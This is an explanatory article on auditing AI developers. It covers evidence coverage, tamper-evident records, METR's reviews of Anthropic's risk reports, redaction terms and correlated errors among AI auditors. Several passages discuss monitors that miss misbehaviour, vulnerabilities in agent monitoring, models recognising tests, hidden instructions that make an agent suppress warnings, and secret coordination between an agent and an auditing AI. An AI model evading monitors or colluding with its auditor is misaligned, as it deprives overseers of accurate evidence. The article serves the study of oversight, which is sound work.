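An attestation shows which code ran, but not that the code worked as intended. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander, mentions a package of AI safeguards that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. An enclave could have confirmed that the package was genuine, but the attestation would have caught the fault only if it covered the rules that were actually running.

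### A perfect record of part of the evidence

Suppose the tester's software saves only the first 500 words of each of Heron's answers. In some answers, Heron declines at first but then gives the dangerous instructions at word 700. The tester hashes, signs and registers the saved transcripts, and three witnesses countersign the root. Every proof passes, but the ledger wrongly shows that Heron refused in those answers.

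Ghanem and Al-Bander write that "integrity is not coverage". Integrity means that nobody has altered a record, while coverage, or completeness, is how much of the relevant evidence the record contains. Better cryptography can improve integrity without improving coverage.

The evidence cited for this is a set of measurements from October 2026 by Certisyn, a company that sells verification services. Certisyn keeps hashes of public web pages so that people can check whether the pages have changed. Its register covered 3,413 addresses and 4,734 observations. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. At 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own limit. At the other eight, it had cut off a compressed file at the limit. A hash of any of these readings would have been correct and could have been signed and witnessed, but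 it would have covered only the beginning of the page.

The company also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between visits. In 294 of them, the new version had exactly as many bytes as the old one, so a program that checked only length would have missed almost 99 per cent of the changes. This supports hashing, and it also shows how much a record depends on what the check's designer chose to compare. The figures come from one vendor's examination of its own system, and they concern web pages. They show that the fault occurs in working software even when its builders were trying to avoid it, but they don't indicate how often AI audits lose evidence this way.

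Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Certisyn's remedy, a declaration of scope attached to every record that an opinion relies on. It has three parts, shown here for the translated requests in record 6:

- **Whether the observation finished.** The tester sent all 1,000 requests and saved every answer in full.
- **What the sample came from.** The tester drew the 1,000 at random from 12,000 translations into three languages.
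- **What the tester left out, and why.** The tester dropped 60 translations because native speakers couldn't understand them.

If a record has no such declaration, the auditor may use it as evidence only about the part somebody observed. The audit report should also give the share of important records that carry a declaration. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep this separate from their grades for how hard a record is to falsify, because a record's completeness doesn't determine how easy it is to alter.

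The tester could lie in the declaration, but "I saved every answer in full" is a specific claim that somebody can check against the files. If words are missing, a tester who made that claim would find it harder to call this an oversight than one who had declared nothing.

A declaration can't reveal a record that nobody registered. Birkholz and colleagues concede that signers can refuse to register statements or submit only some of them. The numbering and signed test plan from the last section help with gaps inside one audit, but not if Northfield commissions three private trial audits and registers only the best. If the ledger's rules required auditors to register each engagement on the day they signed the contract, an abandoned audit would appear as an opening record with no opinion after it. Northfield could still use an auditor who ignored the rule, unless buyers refused opinions from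 such auditors.

Another approach is to compare the ledger with a count that somebody else keeps. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) proposes this for receipts that record access to data. The receipts alone can't show that the set is complete, so the draft would check them against the data source's own activity figures. The Heron ledger contains 6,000 test requests. If Northfield's servers counted 9,000 from the auditor's account, somebody has to explain the other 3,000. The comparison works because the tester and Northfield keep separate counts and don't have the same reasons to falsify them. It fails if they collude, or if the tester ran the extra requests from a different account.

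### What the law requires

Certificate Transparency is the only one of these systems in wide use, because browsers reject unlogged certificates. SCITT's architecture is published, but its supporting standards are unfinished. The hardware-attested audit and Kao's software are prototypes.

AI law has done little to change this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, but as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. A company could comply by keeping logs that its own staff can edit. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. These logs record what a system does in operation, so an auditor could use them as evidence but would still need a separate record of the audit.

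The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act require companies to keep audit reports for set periods, but a company could store an altered report. A rule about witnessed hashes would fit naturally in the FRONTIER Act's longer list of documents for licensed assessors, which includes supporting materials.

An auditor doesn't have to wait for such a rule, because the basic version needs no new technology. Heron's auditor could email the ledger's current root to the regulator, the insurer and the hospital group at the end of each day. If anyone later rewrote the entry recording the access refusal, the ledger would no longer match the root saved in those three inboxes, which neither the auditor nor Northfield controls.

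## What auditors may see and what the public is told

A ledger can preserve only the evidence that reached the auditor. Heron's auditor depends on Northfield for most of that evidence, and the hospital group sees only what the auditor and Northfield publish. Information can be lost at either step. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 provides unusually detailed examples of both kinds of loss.

### Querying, inspecting and asking

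An auditor who has only an account can query the model. This is black-box access: the auditor sees what goes in and what comes out. With enough queries, an auditor can put a ceiling on how often Heron fails. Suppose the auditor sends n randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate p that fits this result solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large n is about 3/n. After 5,000 requests without a dangerous answer, Heron could still fail about once in 1,700 requests, so customers who sent 100,000 requests of the same kind might get 60 dangerous answers. Even that ceiling holds only if customers' requests resemble the auditor's and Heron responds to both in the same way.

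With access to the model's internals, an auditor can retrain a copy of Heron to remove its refusals and test how much it knows about weapons, or search its internal activity for signs of a hidden aim. Such access can help a great deal, as it did when Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent a tool for reading a model's internals. But an auditor can't learn from the weights who at Northfield knew about a fault, or whether the company runs a second model only in its own offices.

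Auditors need access to company records and staff to find evidence that isn't public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. One of the most useful records was the date on which each model became available to most employees. Outsiders can't tell from product launches that an unreleased model is already helping to build its successor.

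Auditors can learn reasons from interviews that nobody wrote down. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR could not have separated these explanations using benchmark scores alone. But interviews and polls also collect impressions, which can be very inaccurate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

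For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Documents that predate the audit are the hardest of this evidence for a company to tailor for the auditor. One of the documents was an unredacted draft in which an Anthropic team criticised the report, and an auditor would rarely find a better guide to where a company's argument is weak. In March 2026, for a similar review of the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

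An auditor with more of one kind of access doesn't necessarily have more of another. In its autumn study, METR had internal data and researchers' time, but it neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. An auditor of Heron could be allowed to attack the model for a month without ever meeting the people who decided to release it.

Developers have better reasons to guard some material than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust colleagues who can't share what they read, much as the public has to trust auditors about evidence it can't see.

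### How to report a refusal

Northfield will refuse some of the auditor's requests, and readers should be able to tell how each refusal limited the audit. A sentence such as "access was limited in some respects" is too vague to show this. A useful entry records what the auditor asked for and when, Northfield's reason for refusing, any substitute it offered, and which part of the opinion is weaker as a result.

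For example, the report might record that the auditor asked on 4 May for the copy of Heron without trained refusals, and that Northfield declined two days later because it feared theft and offered a supervised afternoon on its own computers instead. The auditor could explain that an afternoon was enough to try 200 requests, and that the opinion therefore covers what Heron does when its refusals work, but little of what it could do if they failed. If Northfield gave no reason and offered no substitute, the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues propose would be easier to defend.

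In a real refusal during METR's autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, and it disclosed that the check had been dropped. Readers can't tell from the disclosure whether the answer would have embarrassed Anthropic, but without it they would not have known that the check was planned.

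Requests that an auditor never makes because a refusal seems certain are harder to report. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor could guard against such omissions by signing a list of planned requests before the work starts, as with a test plan. Readers could then compare the list with what the auditor received.

### METR's review of October 2026

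Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models, meaning those with aims their developer did not intend, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its eight claims rest on three main points: the models probably lack the ability to do serious harm covertly, they are probably not badly misaligned in ways that Anthropic has missed, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if one did misbehave. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of models, through automated reviews after the event and controls that can block an action.

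In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They worked under an older agreement, without the wider access that Anthropic had announced five days before they published.

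Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models, as of July 2026, was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards and the alignment training each reassured them less. This makes the conclusion short-lived, because each more capable model weakens the main reason for it.

On the second support, the evaluators found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a serious criticism even if the report's conclusion is correct, because an evaluator can agree with a report and learn little from it. In an invented example, a reader starts out 80 per cent sure that the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods return "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent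 of the time when it is high. Reading "low" in the report should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 83 per cent. If the methods returned "low" just 10 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the same result would raise it to 97 per cent. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make tests of alignment less informative in the same way.

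The withheld material is relevant to the third support. Anthropic left some examples from the internal report out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hospital group that read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

Anthropic may not have intended this. A company has a legitimate security reason to withhold examples of what a monitor missed, since they could help people evade it, while examples of the monitor working are safer to publish. Redacting purely for security will therefore tend to make a company's safeguards look better than they are. An outside reader with access to the full version is well placed to correct that impression.

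METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers. METR would probably have disagreed on the basis of the report alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

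In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, but saying only that would be a poor summary. Readers need the published reasoning to tell whether METR endorsed the company's argument or only reached the same conclusion.

### What companies can stop an evaluator from publishing

The terms of Jurkovic and colleagues' review let Anthropic veto it entirely or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Other engagements have had different terms.

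METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies could withdraw, and they could have sensitive details redacted or anonymized. They received a draft as a courtesy but had no right to approve it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

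| Engagement | What METR could see | What the company could stop | What it did stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Non-public information about AI agents in use inside each company | Taking part at all, and the publication of sensitive or identifying details | Nothing important beyond what METR marked in the text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review, or any part | Nothing |
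| Study of faster AI research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Employee-like access, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Not METR's risk analysis | METR is to publish its results |

Anthropic removed a great deal from the November review but did not use its power over the October review, where it had the most. This is probably because evaluators learn more secrets in 11 weeks inside a company than by reading one document. A lack of redactions is therefore not a reliable sign of openness, since a shallow review may contain nothing worth redacting. A veto can also affect what is published without being used, if the evaluator leaves out in advance whatever might provoke it.

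The right to withdraw deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a company could leave the pilot when it saw that the findings were likely to be bad, and the published results would cover only the companies that stayed. All four companies did stay. Anonymous findings are a separate problem, because a customer who learns that one of four developers has a serious weakness can't act on it without knowing which one.

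Access terms should also cover what happens after the report. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in live use, and that METR has not verified this. An evaluator whose access ends with the report cannot check such a claim.

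### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes the fullest recent argument for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, because a report can include enough evidence for readers to judge for themselves.

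Cotra doubts that verification is the right place to start, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too broad to cleanly confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate and publish what they find, as scientists do, until there is enough shared knowledge to write standards. Brundage and colleagues worry that publication alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details must stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The two positions overlap, since Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff make perfect openness impossible, and Brundage and colleagues want published reasoning. They still disagree about whether, in unclear cases, the burden of justification should fall on those who want to publish a document or those who want to withhold it.

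Publication lets readers check the reasoning. In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic's summary of the staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such an error matters more in a small sample, and readers could not find it from a summary that gave only the total. METR also published its original review and a later version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company changed after criticism.

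Readers can also see how much detail Anthropic's public wording left out. As Brinsa recounts, the company's public report in August described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling, which would have been equally true of a factor of 1.2. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a value above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its November study, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

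Publication also makes it possible to compare auditors. Outsiders know that one audit under the Digital Services Act tested a single video only because the reports were made public. Cotra argues that companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods. Disclosing evaluators' ties to companies lets readers judge whether conflicts of interest were handled well enough. METR disclosed that one member of its November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

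Cotra adds a benefit for the developers. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to share safety methods privately, so they learn about one another's work mostly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy the methods.

### What publication can damage

METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best test of the objections because so much was redacted from it. The study records Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the removed information was commercially sensitive.

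This argument is stronger than the usual one about trade secrets. Publishing evidence that shows how to build better models faster could speed up the whole industry, including its less careful companies, and the people who most want to read that evidence are often those who most want the industry to slow down. The argument doesn't apply to a description of how a company monitors its models, which helps competitors to be safer, as Cotra wants. Documents that contain both kinds of information are harder to judge, and in November the company decided those cases alone, despite its commercial interest.

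Readers can check some of METR's conclusions more fully than others. They can question its estimate that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also published the results of alternative analyses, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. But readers can't properly check METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, because METR weighed the competing explanations partly with evidence that outsiders can't see.

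Security justifies withholding an account of a safeguard's gaps only until someone has closed them. The risk of gaming also justifies a delay. If the auditor of Heron published all 5,000 requests, Northfield could train its next model on them and pass without making the model safer. Even METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which Cotra gives as an example of openness, came with an appendix on methods but without the prompts or code. An auditor can publish a handful of the requests at first, and all of them once the test uses new ones.

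The objection that publication makes staff less candid has the least evidence for or against it. An engineer might tell the auditor that the meeting to approve Heron's release lasted ten minutes. If the auditor publishes the remark and the engineer's manager can guess who made it, the auditor will hear fewer such remarks next year, and Northfield's staff may stop writing down their doubts. Paraphrasing and leaving out names will usually protect the speaker in a company of thousands but not in a safety team of eight, where the auditor may do better to use the remark as a lead to find a document that confirms it.

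All four objections are about particular items, and most weaken with time. None is a reason to hide which questions the auditor asked, which requests the company refused, or how much the opinion depends on evidence readers can't see.

### New York City's posting rule

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

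The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign. Local Law 144 relies on publicity and sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

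In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as a covered tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

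Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have decided that the law did not apply to them or stopped using the tool. A job applicant who read all 18 reports could not tell which explanation was right or how typical the 18 were.

The city's own enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's public helpline about such tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty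 about which companies the law covers. But borderline cases alone can't explain so large a difference, and the Comptroller could discover it only because a second team could examine the same companies.

That experience is a reason to publish a list of the AI developers that owe an audit report. The Illinois Act defines covered developers by computing power and revenue, which leaves less room for interpretation than New York's definition, but private companies don't always publish either number. If the state listed the developers it considers covered, anyone could tell on the due date whether a report was missing. A central register of the reports would also save the hospital group from searching each company's website.

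### Redactions, full copies and published hashes

Between publishing everything and publishing only a verdict, there are several arrangements that auditors can combine.

The simplest option is a redacted report that accurately describes what was left out. METR's November study includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. That right places little burden on the company and is valuable to readers. It has limits, though, because METR found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

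A regulator can receive the full copy, as the federal bill would require and Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases. The regulator, which has no commercial interest, can then check whether each redaction was fair, but only if it has the time and employs people who can understand the material. Brundage and colleagues also say boards and executives should get the full report, but a board that reads about weak monitoring has no duty to tell the hospital group.

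A published hash, or commitment, helps readers who can't see the evidence now but may see it later. For example, if the auditor of Heron relies on a memo that Northfield won't release, a published hash of the memo lets anyone who later obtains it check that it hasn't been changed.

1. The auditor generates a long random number, r, and computes c = H(r ‖ E), the hash of the number and the memo joined together.
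2. The auditor prints c in the public report beside the finding that depends on the memo, and keeps r and E in secure storage.
3. Two years later a court, a regulator or Northfield itself brings the memo into the open. Whoever holds r releases it as well.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash. If it equals c, this is the very memo that the auditor had when the report came out.

The random number prevents guessing, as it does for redacted fields, so the hash c reveals nothing about the memo's contents. A company therefore can't cite trade secrets as a reason not to print the hash. The hash also makes it risky for Northfield to alter the memo before a court asks for it.

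The auditor should personally compute the hash from the original file before leaving the building. This matters when evaluators work on the developer's own hardware, as METR's team at Anthropic does, because the file may stay behind when they leave.

A long report might rely on 40 withheld documents. If the auditor hashes each one separately, with its own random number, it can later reveal one without exposing the other 39. METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss would be a natural place for these hashes, with one in each row.

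Auditors can use the same method on their tests. If the auditor publishes a hash of the 5,000 requests before testing begins and releases the requests after retiring them, readers can confirm that nobody replaced hard requests with easy ones after seeing the results.

### What a published hash does not tell the reader

On the day the report appears, the hospital group can learn almost nothing about a document from its hash. The hash is 64 characters long whatever the file contains. The group has to rely on the auditor's description of the document, because nobody can recover the document from the hash to check it.

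A later match doesn't show that the memo is true or that it supports the finding. If the memo reports that monitors caught 90 per cent of planted faults, a match will confirm only that the auditor had a document containing that figure. Someone who can read the test records would have to check whether only obvious faults were planted.

Selective disclosure is a subtler problem. Northfield could write one memo in favour of releasing Heron and another against it, publish both hashes, and later reveal only the memo that made it look wise. Readers would find that the memo matched its hash. To guard against this, the auditor can publish a numbered list with a short description of every document, and the regulator can be given the right to open any of them. The regulator needn't open them all. If the auditor had misdescribed four of 40 documents, a random check of ten would have about a 70 per cent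 chance of including at least one of the four. But the list covers only what the auditor chose to put on it, and a document that Northfield never handed over has no hash.

The hash commitment also proves only that the memo existed by the day the hash was published. It doesn't show whether Northfield wrote the memo before releasing Heron or the week before the auditor arrived.

Finally, someone has to be able and willing to open the commitment. If the auditor loses r or Northfield deletes the only copy of the memo, nobody can check the hash in the report. A contract can reduce that risk by naming who keeps the files, for how long, and who can demand them. Without such a clause, Northfield could appear open by publishing hashes but never have to produce the documents.

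## When auditors rely on AI models

The auditor of Heron has 6,000 test transcripts to score and perhaps months of Northfield's internal messages to search. Few audit firms have enough people to read all that, so many will have an AI model do the first reading. Suppose someone gets dangerous help from Heron by disguising a weapons question as one about cleaning brewery tanks. If the audit firm uses Heron to read the transcripts, Heron will probably miss the disguise again, and the firm will record the answer as harmless. This can happen even if the firm has no financial reason to favour Northfield.

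Another model in Heron's family could make the same mistake, because models in a family come from the same developer and share much of their design and training. An attacker can exploit this, since a hidden instruction that makes one model ignore a problem may well work on the others.

Developers already use their own models to review their records. At Anthropic, a setting switched off the bioweapon filters on contractors' chats, along with the logging of suspicious messages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A few people could check those flags in a week or two, but finding what Claude missed in the remaining chats would be much harder.

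A model can miss an incident because the data it searches is incomplete, even if it has no blind spot. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that when Anthropic searched for cybersecurity tests in which its models had gone beyond the intended target, the first search left out some transcripts. A fourth incident came to light while the company was assembling material for METR. Another company's model would also have missed it if it had searched the same incomplete set.

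### How often both miss the same fault

Suppose Heron has probability p of missing a fault, and the auditor's model has the same probability. If their misses are unrelated, both miss with probability p². *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives a formula that also covers related misses. For two models with the same p, it becomes

probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

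Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the models' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the models always miss the same faults. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055. Both models therefore miss the same 5.5 per cent of faults, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent.

The difference looks larger if we count only the faults Heron missed, since an audit adds something only when it catches one of those. Heron misses 100 out of 1,000 faults. An auditor with independent errors would catch 90 of those 100, but this one catches 45.

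Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If n models all have the same correlation with one another, their effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey researchers use this formula because ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. With ρ = 0.5, nine models count as only 1.8 independent ones. A thousand would count as slightly less than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

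### How similar AI models' mistakes are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli marked the answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

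A majority vote of all nine AI models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. A unanimous verdict from several AI models in an audit report is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

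Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable minority view. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 1.99 on another test with fixed right answers. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human readers would have been worth four to six votes.

Studies of other tasks found similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

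The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Both studies predate today's best models, which may share more of their mistakes if the trend has continued.

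Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how much models have in common. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. An AI auditor reading Heron's transcripts doesn't choose between letters, so that pattern wouldn't affect it.

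The correlation between pairs of reviewers also does not show how often a whole panel misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat Kohli's panel of nine as worth two votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults, there may be 4.6 per cent that every reviewer of this kind would miss, however many the auditor adds. But Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the correlation could be the same if some faults are merely harder to find than others. In one version of that explanation, only 0.94 per cent of faults would get past all nine reviewers, and fewer would get past a larger panel. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three reviewers to tell the two explanations apart.

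### Whether another company's model helps

In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 on average between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

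Experiments in which one model checks another's work are closer to auditing, and they suggest using a checker from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Checking improved the results most when the answers came from another family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Northfield's newest and most capable model could therefore be a particularly poor choice for auditing Heron.

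Models also tend to give higher ratings to work by models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of downloadable models. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others, although no judge rated its own answers. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61 per cent. The study also found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of comparisons, a separate fault that an audit firm would need to test for.

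In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than models from other families did. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used one judge from OpenAI and one from Google and found no consistent advantage for either judge's family.

Models from different companies can also complement each other. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that, when looking for security flaws in software, some models are better at following the possible paths through a program and others at tracking how it uses memory. However, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found the same types of flaw in code that three different models wrote from identical instructions. A model that would have written the same flawed code as Northfield may not detect the flaws.

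An audit firm should therefore avoid using models from the auditee's model family, but it shouldn't treat a second company's model as fully independent confirmation. A program with fixed rules is a better check than an AI model for questions a rule can settle, such as whether Northfield tested each version of Heron before releasing it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar case for checking AI-written code. Such a program won't share Heron's blind spots, though the programmer may still get the rule wrong.

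### Three grades of independence

The Illinois Act's limits on financial ties wouldn't stop an audit firm from using Heron to audit Heron. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that every audit of an AI agent, a system that uses tools and acts with little supervision, report three grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
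|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The AI system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, with the same managers | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the model's provider, who can edit the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the models and tools come from different companies | The provider, but only by inventing a record before it enters the ledger |
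| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, which appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component; the auditor uses several companies' models or fixed-rule checks, and gets its data separately | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades for control, technology and evidence. Suppose Northfield hires an outside firm, which uses Heron to read Northfield's ordinary logs. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. The overall grade would still be 0 if a regulator appointed the firm instead.

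Ghanem and Al-Bander defend this rule by imagining a company that wants a good report it doesn't deserve. The company needs only one weakness in the audit, and high grades elsewhere don't make up for it. If the company controls the auditor, it can get any opinion signed. If the auditor's AI has the same blind spots as the company's system, the auditor won't see the fault. If the company can rewrite the logs, they may not show the fault at all.

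If either side won't disclose what technology it uses, the technology grade can't go above 1. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the opinion depends on, so one editable log can lower the grade of an otherwise well-protected file. The same scheme applies when an AI agent audits an ordinary company. For example, if the company used a model to draft its invoices, an auditor that checked them with the same model would get 0 for technology.

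### What the grades imply for different audits

To compare audits with different grades, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an AI agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders. They consider four faults:

- a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning;
- a duplicate invoice with altered payee details;
- an employee who rewrites the log afterwards;
- secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's AI.

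If the agent misses a fault, the chance that the audit reports it is the chance that the auditor's AI catches it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then reports it. This is zero if the evidence couldn't have revealed the fault. The worst case is the fault least likely to be reported, which is the one a deliberate cheat would choose.

| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Worst case | Average of four faults |
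|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team, auditee's model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| External firm, auditee's model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% | 46.5% |
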